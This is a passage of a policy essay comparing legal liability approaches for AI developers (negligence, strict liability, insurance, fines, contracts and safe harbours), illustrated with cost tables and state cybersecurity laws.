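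Reasonable care is an objective standard, so a developer can't excuse itself by saying it had never heard of a common technique, or that the whole industry was equally careless. But because experts disagree about good AI practice, Choi suggests that courts might instead use "customary care", the standard for doctors and lawyers. A doctor who follows a recognised minority school of medicine is not negligent just because most doctors would disagree. Developers could likewise use different safety methods, though courts could still penalise obviously unacceptable ones.

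A customary-care standard seems risky for an industry with about ten large developers. If all of them routinely wrote the $0.1m document and skipped the $2m test, that could become the custom. Under a standard of ordinary reasonable care, a court could still find the whole industry careless.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is an early test of whether negligence law can apply to AI developers without a new statute. A mother alleges that her son became dependent on a role-playing chatbot and that the resulting psychological harm led to his suicide. According to Fathom, a group that promotes private verification of AI systems, the court let a negligence claim proceed, relying on the allegation that the developers had known of the product's inherent risks and created a foreseeable danger by releasing it.

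That ruling shows that outcome-based liability can cover harm that the new process laws don't. A single death like this one falls far below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe. The ruling doesn't establish that the company was careless.

Fathom objects that courts set the standard of care only after someone is hurt, and that the judges and jurors who set it aren't experts. A juror might have to decide whether a company chose its safety tests sensibly ten years earlier, when the field was very different. Expert witnesses can help the juror understand the old technology, but the verdict may still come too late to give developers much guidance on what to do now.

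### A developer that can't pay

In the earlier comparison, the developer could pay for the whole $500m accident. Suppose instead that it has $150m in assets and no insurance. The test still costs $2m and cuts the chance of the accident from 2% to 1%.

| Rule | Expected cost if it skips the test | Expected cost if it runs the test |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $3m in damages | $3.5m ($2m for the test, $1.5m in damages) |
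| Negligence | $3m in damages | $2m for the test |
| Strict liability with compulsory insurance for $500m | $10m premium | $7m ($2m for the test, $5m premium) |

Under strict liability, the developer now skips the test. The test still prevents $5m of expected harm, but it saves the developer only $1.5m because the developer can't pay more than $150m. Negligence works better because running the test removes the developer's liability altogether. In this example, a developer with more than $100m would run the test under negligence, but it would need more than $200m to do so under strict liability.

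The same problem can affect very rich companies. The calculation is the same, with dollar amounts a thousand times larger, for a developer with $150bn that could spend $2bn to cut the risk of a $500bn disaster from 2% to 1%.

Negligence has this advantage only if courts correctly judge whether developers were careful. If they wrongly excused careless developers and wrongly blamed careful ones more than about 22% of the time, the developer with $150m would save money by skipping the test. An error rate that high is plausible when nobody agrees on what good practice is.

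Weil would solve the problem by requiring more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. The premiums in the table assume that the insurer charges exactly its expected cost and can tell whether the developer ran the test. If it can't tell, it will charge the same premium either way, and the test will save the developer nothing. The insurer therefore needs someone to inspect the developer's safety work, so a strict liability regime would end up with a private version of a process duty.

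Insurance also has an upper limit, since no insurer could cover a $1 trillion loss. The United States dealt with this problem for nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required operators to buy insurance up to a limit and left the public to bear most of the risk above it. Weil rejects that approach for AI because regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody knows how to guarantee the safety of an extremely capable model.

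### Making the developer disprove causation

The negligence figures are also based on the assumption that a developer that skips the test pays for any accident that follows. Under ordinary rules, it owes damages only for accidents the test would have prevented, which are half of the total. The developer's expected damages for skipping a $2m test therefore depend on how the court treats causation.

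| How the court treats causation | Developer that can pay $500m | Developer with $150m |
|---|---|---|
| The victim has only the statistics, which fall just short of proof | $0 | $0 |
| Evidence shows which accidents the test would have prevented | $5m | $1.5m |
| The court presumes causation, and the developer can't disprove it | $10m | $3m |

Only the last approach gives the developer with $150m a reason to run the test. Under a presumption of causation, once a victim proves that the developer skipped a required test, the developer has to prove that the test would not have prevented the accident. It is reasonable to put this burden on the developer, because it has the logs and the model, and its own omission is the reason nobody has the test results.

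A process duty can also help victims who have to prove causation. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), by the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, observes that people harmed by AI may not sue because they don't know, or can't show, that an AI system was responsible. Assessments and audits can give them that information.

A presumption of causation could go too far. A developer that filed its yearly framework a week late should not have to prove that the delay didn't cause a cyberattack. Legislators could apply the presumption only when the developer violated a requirement meant to prevent the kind of accident that occurred. Courts already impose that limit when they treat the violation of a safety statute as evidence of carelessness.

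They would also have to decide how much a developer should owe once a court finds it liable. Musser (2025), in *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software*, points out that supporters of software liability have focused far more on the standard of care than on this question.

A more modest and sensible change would let courts treat a failed process as evidence of negligence. This would give them something concrete to examine, which should reduce mistakes about whether a developer took reasonable care. But if the evidence is that a company broke a promise in its own framework, companies will promise less. The rule would work better if a regulator set the minimum steps. Conversely, Choi would treat compliance with good standards as persuasive but not conclusive evidence of reasonable care, so a victim could still show that a standard was too weak.

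### Fines before anyone is hurt

Choi gives the example of a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody. The driver isn't liable for negligence, because there is no injury, but can still get a ticket. The case for process penalties in AI is similar, because a regulator can act before a catastrophe and doesn't have to prove what would have happened if the developer had obeyed the rule.

A fine can also deter a developer that couldn't pay for the harm. A company with $150m can't pay for a $500m accident, but it can pay a $40m fine. If the regulator would discover a skipped test only 5% of the time, the fine has to exceed $40m for skipping a $2m test to cost more, on average, than running it.

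This table compares that requirement with actual maximum fines. It assumes that skipping the test is a single violation, that the regulator always obtains the maximum fine, and that the test costs €2m in Europe.

| Law | Maximum fine | Chance of detection needed to deter skipping the test |
|---|---|---|
| California | $1m | Even certain detection is not enough |
| New York and Illinois, first violation | $1m | Even certain detection is not enough |
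| New York and Illinois, repeat violation | $3m | 67% |
| New York's bill as first passed, first violation | $10m | 20% |
| EU, provider with €1bn turnover | €30m | 6.7% |
| EU, provider with €10bn turnover | €300m | 0.7% |

The American fines are too small to deter violations on their own. The EU's could deter them even with fairly weak detection, if the Commission is willing to impose fines near the maximum.

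A regulator can use smaller fines if developers are also strictly liable for harm. The developer with $150m would then save only $0.5m by skipping the test, so the expected fine only has to exceed that amount. With a 5% chance of detection, a fine just above $10m is enough, a quarter of what a regulator would need without strict liability. The same fine would be enough for a richer developer whose victims collect in only 30% of cases. This is a strong argument for using both kinds of liability, although California's $1m fine would still need a detection rate above 50% to deter developers from skipping the test.

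The main objection to process penalties is that the regulator has to know which test to require. Weil points out that officials understand advanced models less well than developers do and must write rules before an accident has shown what can go wrong, so some rules will be too strict and others too lax. If the rule only requires developers to assess risks, the regulator doesn't have to choose the test, but a developer may comply with the $0.1m document. Process penalties are therefore most useful for steps that are clearly worthwhile and easy to check, such as stopping a test when agents escape or reporting the escape.

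Weil accepts a role for regulation where lawsuits can't help. Suppose one company publishes a model, a foreign rival learns from it, and a third company hurries its own release to stay ahead. If the hurried model then hurts someone, no court would plausibly hold the first company liable.

Opinion is similarly divided about other software. Lipner (2024), in *Incentives for Improving Software Security*, considers tort liability the wrong approach and prefers rules that make companies' development processes transparent. Miller (2024), in *Navigating Data Security Challenges*, recommends that the FTC and state attorneys general continue to penalise unreasonable security case by case, and suggests that Congress could let the FTC obtain compensation for consumers. Such a power would partly remove the division between liability for process and liability for harm, since one case could both penalise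 poor security and compensate consumers.

### Contracts and private standards

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, thinks tort law could do great damage to AI. Ball argues that many important technologies, including COVID vaccines, rocket launches and the internet, developed under some protection from liability, and that software has mostly escaped liability too. Ball compares tort cases to a casino in which a few lucky people win large sums. American courts may also widen even a narrow liability rule, as they have gradually done with such rules before.

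Ball prefers to let companies and their customers divide the risk by contract. AI systems could negotiate terms for each commercial use, so a florist might get more generous protection than a hospital. Private bodies could review and enforce the contracts, lawmakers could set minimum terms, and participating developers would be shielded from tort claims. Customers would get more predictable compensation than a lawsuit offers, perhaps including compensation for financial losses that negligence law seldom covers.

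A reader rightly objected to Ball that a bystander has no contract with the developer. Hugging Face, for example, never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. The terms a bystander would accept also depend on what the law would provide without a contract. If a careless developer doesn't pay, the victim bears the loss, even though the victim could have done much less to prevent it.

Ball suggests that contracts could include compensation for third parties. But a developer and its customer have little reason to agree to this unless those third parties could otherwise sue them. Contracts therefore seem a good way to divide losses between businesses that deal with each other, but a poor replacement for tort law when third parties are harmed.

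Ball doesn't claim that contracts would prevent catastrophes, and thinks that liability alone only weakly encourages companies to reduce extreme risks, because managers tend to avoid thinking about them. For those risks, Ball considers a central regulator or industry standards, with a safe harbour for companies that comply. Ball's position on catastrophes is therefore closer to process regulation than the general warning about tort law might suggest.

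### Immunity for a good process

In *Standards for Software Liability*, James Dempsey proposes basing liability on both a product's flaws and the process used to develop it. Companies would be liable for any flaw on a list of those that no product should contain. For other flaws, a company that followed a good development process would have a safe harbour. Dempsey argues that any approach to software liability must define "How buggy is too buggy?", and that existing guidelines for secure development can't do this because they describe a process and are not definite enough to decide a lawsuit. Livesay (2024), in *Stanford's Dempsey calls for mix of legislation and standards*, reports that regulators would base the list on flaws that attackers commonly exploit.

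This would suit some parts of AI safety better than others. Regulators could set minimum standards for the computer systems that contain a model, as they could for any other software. But nobody has a list of the flaws that make a model's behaviour dangerous, or a reliable way to remove them.

In *Shields Up For Software*, Bambauer and Teplinsky (2023) propose something similar. Companies would be automatically liable for the worst practices, such as shipping a product with an administrator password that can't be changed, and immune for each aspect of a product that follows the best ones. Bambauer and Teplinsky think American cybersecurity law pays too much attention to process, so they would also require specific protections for immunity, such as encryption of sensitive data. They recognise that companies may do no more than immunity requires, so they would set the requirements high.

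A safe harbour that requires too little can be worse than having none. Take a developer that faces $10m in expected damages if it skips the $2m test. If the law grants immunity to any developer that spends $0.1m on a risk assessment, the developer writes the assessment and skips the test. Expected harm stays at $10m, and victims can no longer collect damages. If immunity requires the test itself, the developer runs it and expected harm falls to $5m.

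Someone also has to verify that the company met the requirements. Bambauer and Teplinsky would at first let developers choose between certifying themselves and hiring an outside inspector, hoping that customers would trust the stricter option more. The early FTC assessments suggest that many companies would choose an easy review. Some commenters told NTIA they doubted that AI companies should have safe harbours at all, and one warned of "liability-washing", in which a company commissions an audit mainly to escape liability.

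Bambauer and Teplinsky would also cap damages for small companies. They argue that a company doesn't have to face the full cost of the harm, because the prospect of bankruptcy is usually incentive enough. In the example, the prospect of losing all $150m is enough to make the developer run the test under negligence, where running it removes the liability, but not under strict liability.

### Ohio's experiment

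Ohio has had a data-security safe harbour since 2018. Mike DeWine, then the state's attorney general, had spent years negotiating with the insurer Nationwide over a 2012 breach, and nobody could say what reasonable security meant. He convened a group of experts, who decided to offer companies an incentive because threats had not worked.

The Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs* gives companies a defence against tort claims that blame a breach on their lack of reasonable security. To qualify, a company must "create, maintain, and comply with" a written security programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. *Ohio's Data Protection Act and/as a Process-Based Approach to "Reasonable" Security* (Ray, 2022) argues that the law in effect defines reasonable security as a process.

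Because Ohio's law uses the words "comply with", documents alone should not earn its protection. A hospital that bought encryption software but let its staff ignore it should not qualify. One of the recognised frameworks for hospitals is the HIPAA Security Rule, and OCR found in its audits that few organisations had met the rule's risk-analysis duty. Many hospitals would therefore get no protection if Ohio courts applied the condition strictly, but the law would reward symbolic compliance if courts accepted any plausible set of written policies.

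The Ohio legislature expected its law to bring fewer lawsuits and quicker decisions, according to Quinn Emanuel. *Carrot Beats Stick* (Curtiss, 2026) reports that no court had tested the law and that its effect on security was unknown. One of the law's sponsors thinks it already discourages people from suing, but fewer lawsuits wouldn't show that data is safer.

Other states have changed the bargain in ways that would matter for AI.

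| State | What the company gains | Notable condition |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | Defence against tort claims | Must follow its programme and update it within a year when the framework changes |
| Utah | Defence that also covers a poor response to a breach or a failure to notify victims | No defence if the company knew of the threat, did not act in reasonable time, and the threat caused the breach |
| Connecticut | Protection from punitive damages only | No protection for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
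| Iowa | Defence against tort claims | Must spend at least its "maximum probable loss" on the programme |

Iowa's legal test rewards spending, even on measures that don't work. Curtiss explains that a company multiplies the possible damage by its probability. For the AI developer, that would be 2% of $500m, or $10m. A developer could qualify by spending $10m on useless measures, while one that bought the effective $2m test would not. A developer that put the probability at 0.2% would have to spend only $1m. Curtiss likewise worries that a crafty organisation could use uncertain figures to reduce both its spending and its liability.

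Utah's exception is the most useful for AI. OpenAI had warnings weeks before the July attack, so a similar exception would probably have removed any immunity for the attack. But a company can keep its immunity by not looking for threats. Legislators could avoid this by also making immunity conditional on a proper search for risks, and by letting victims rebut the defence with evidence that the search was superficial.

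Curtiss considers Connecticut's reward, an exemption from punitive damages, too small to change what companies do. But victims keep their right to compensation, which leaves developers with most of their incentive to prevent harm. The reward would fit poorly with Weil's plan, which relies on punitive damages to deter catastrophes.

A safe harbour for AI also needs a recognised framework. Ohio relied mainly on standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Choi's *NIST's Software Un-Standards* notes that NIST's similar work on AI has renewed hopes of a quick fix for software liability. But Choi's earlier article points out that NIST's AI framework acknowledges a lack of consensus on how to measure AI risks. If a legislature granted immunity for following that framework, courts would have to judge compliance with what is still mostly a list of principles. HIPAA's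 recognised-practices law, which lets a regulator reduce a penalty but doesn't block lawsuits, is a safer model until AI standards improve.

### Protecting candid assessments

The claim in *Garcia* relies on what the developers allegedly knew. If a chatbot company had written in a risk assessment that lonely teenagers might become dependent on its product, that sentence would be strong evidence for a plaintiff. The company's lawyers would therefore have the same reason to soften its assessments as lawyers who handle data breaches. Vaguer wording would make the plaintiff's case harder to prove, though it wouldn't excuse the company for ignoring an obvious danger.

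A legislature could prevent plaintiffs from using risk assessments in court. Bambauer and Teplinsky suggest confidential reporting to a federal agency, with protection from lawsuits and enforcement. They cite a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats, which bars the government from basing regulatory action against a company on information the company shares. That protection may encourage companies to report attacks by others, but it would be too generous for a developer's own failures, since a developer could avoid a fine by reporting that it had skipped every test.

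Complete secrecy would also deny victims the information that NTIA thinks they need. A narrower protection could cover the assessor's opinions and recommendations but not the underlying facts, such as test results, activity logs and the decision to continue a test. The regulator would see the whole document and could still penalise the developer for ignoring it. Schwarcz and colleagues' proposal for breach investigations similarly separates candid analysis from technical evidence.

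Under this rule, a plaintiff in a case like *Garcia* could still obtain records of what the chatbot did and what the company's tests found, but not an employee's speculation about what might go wrong. Some plaintiffs would lose cases they would otherwise have won, because an internal warning is often the clearest proof that a company foresaw the danger. Those losses are worth accepting only if the regulator reads the assessments and acts on them. If it has too few staff to do so, the protection would mainly help companies hide what they knew.
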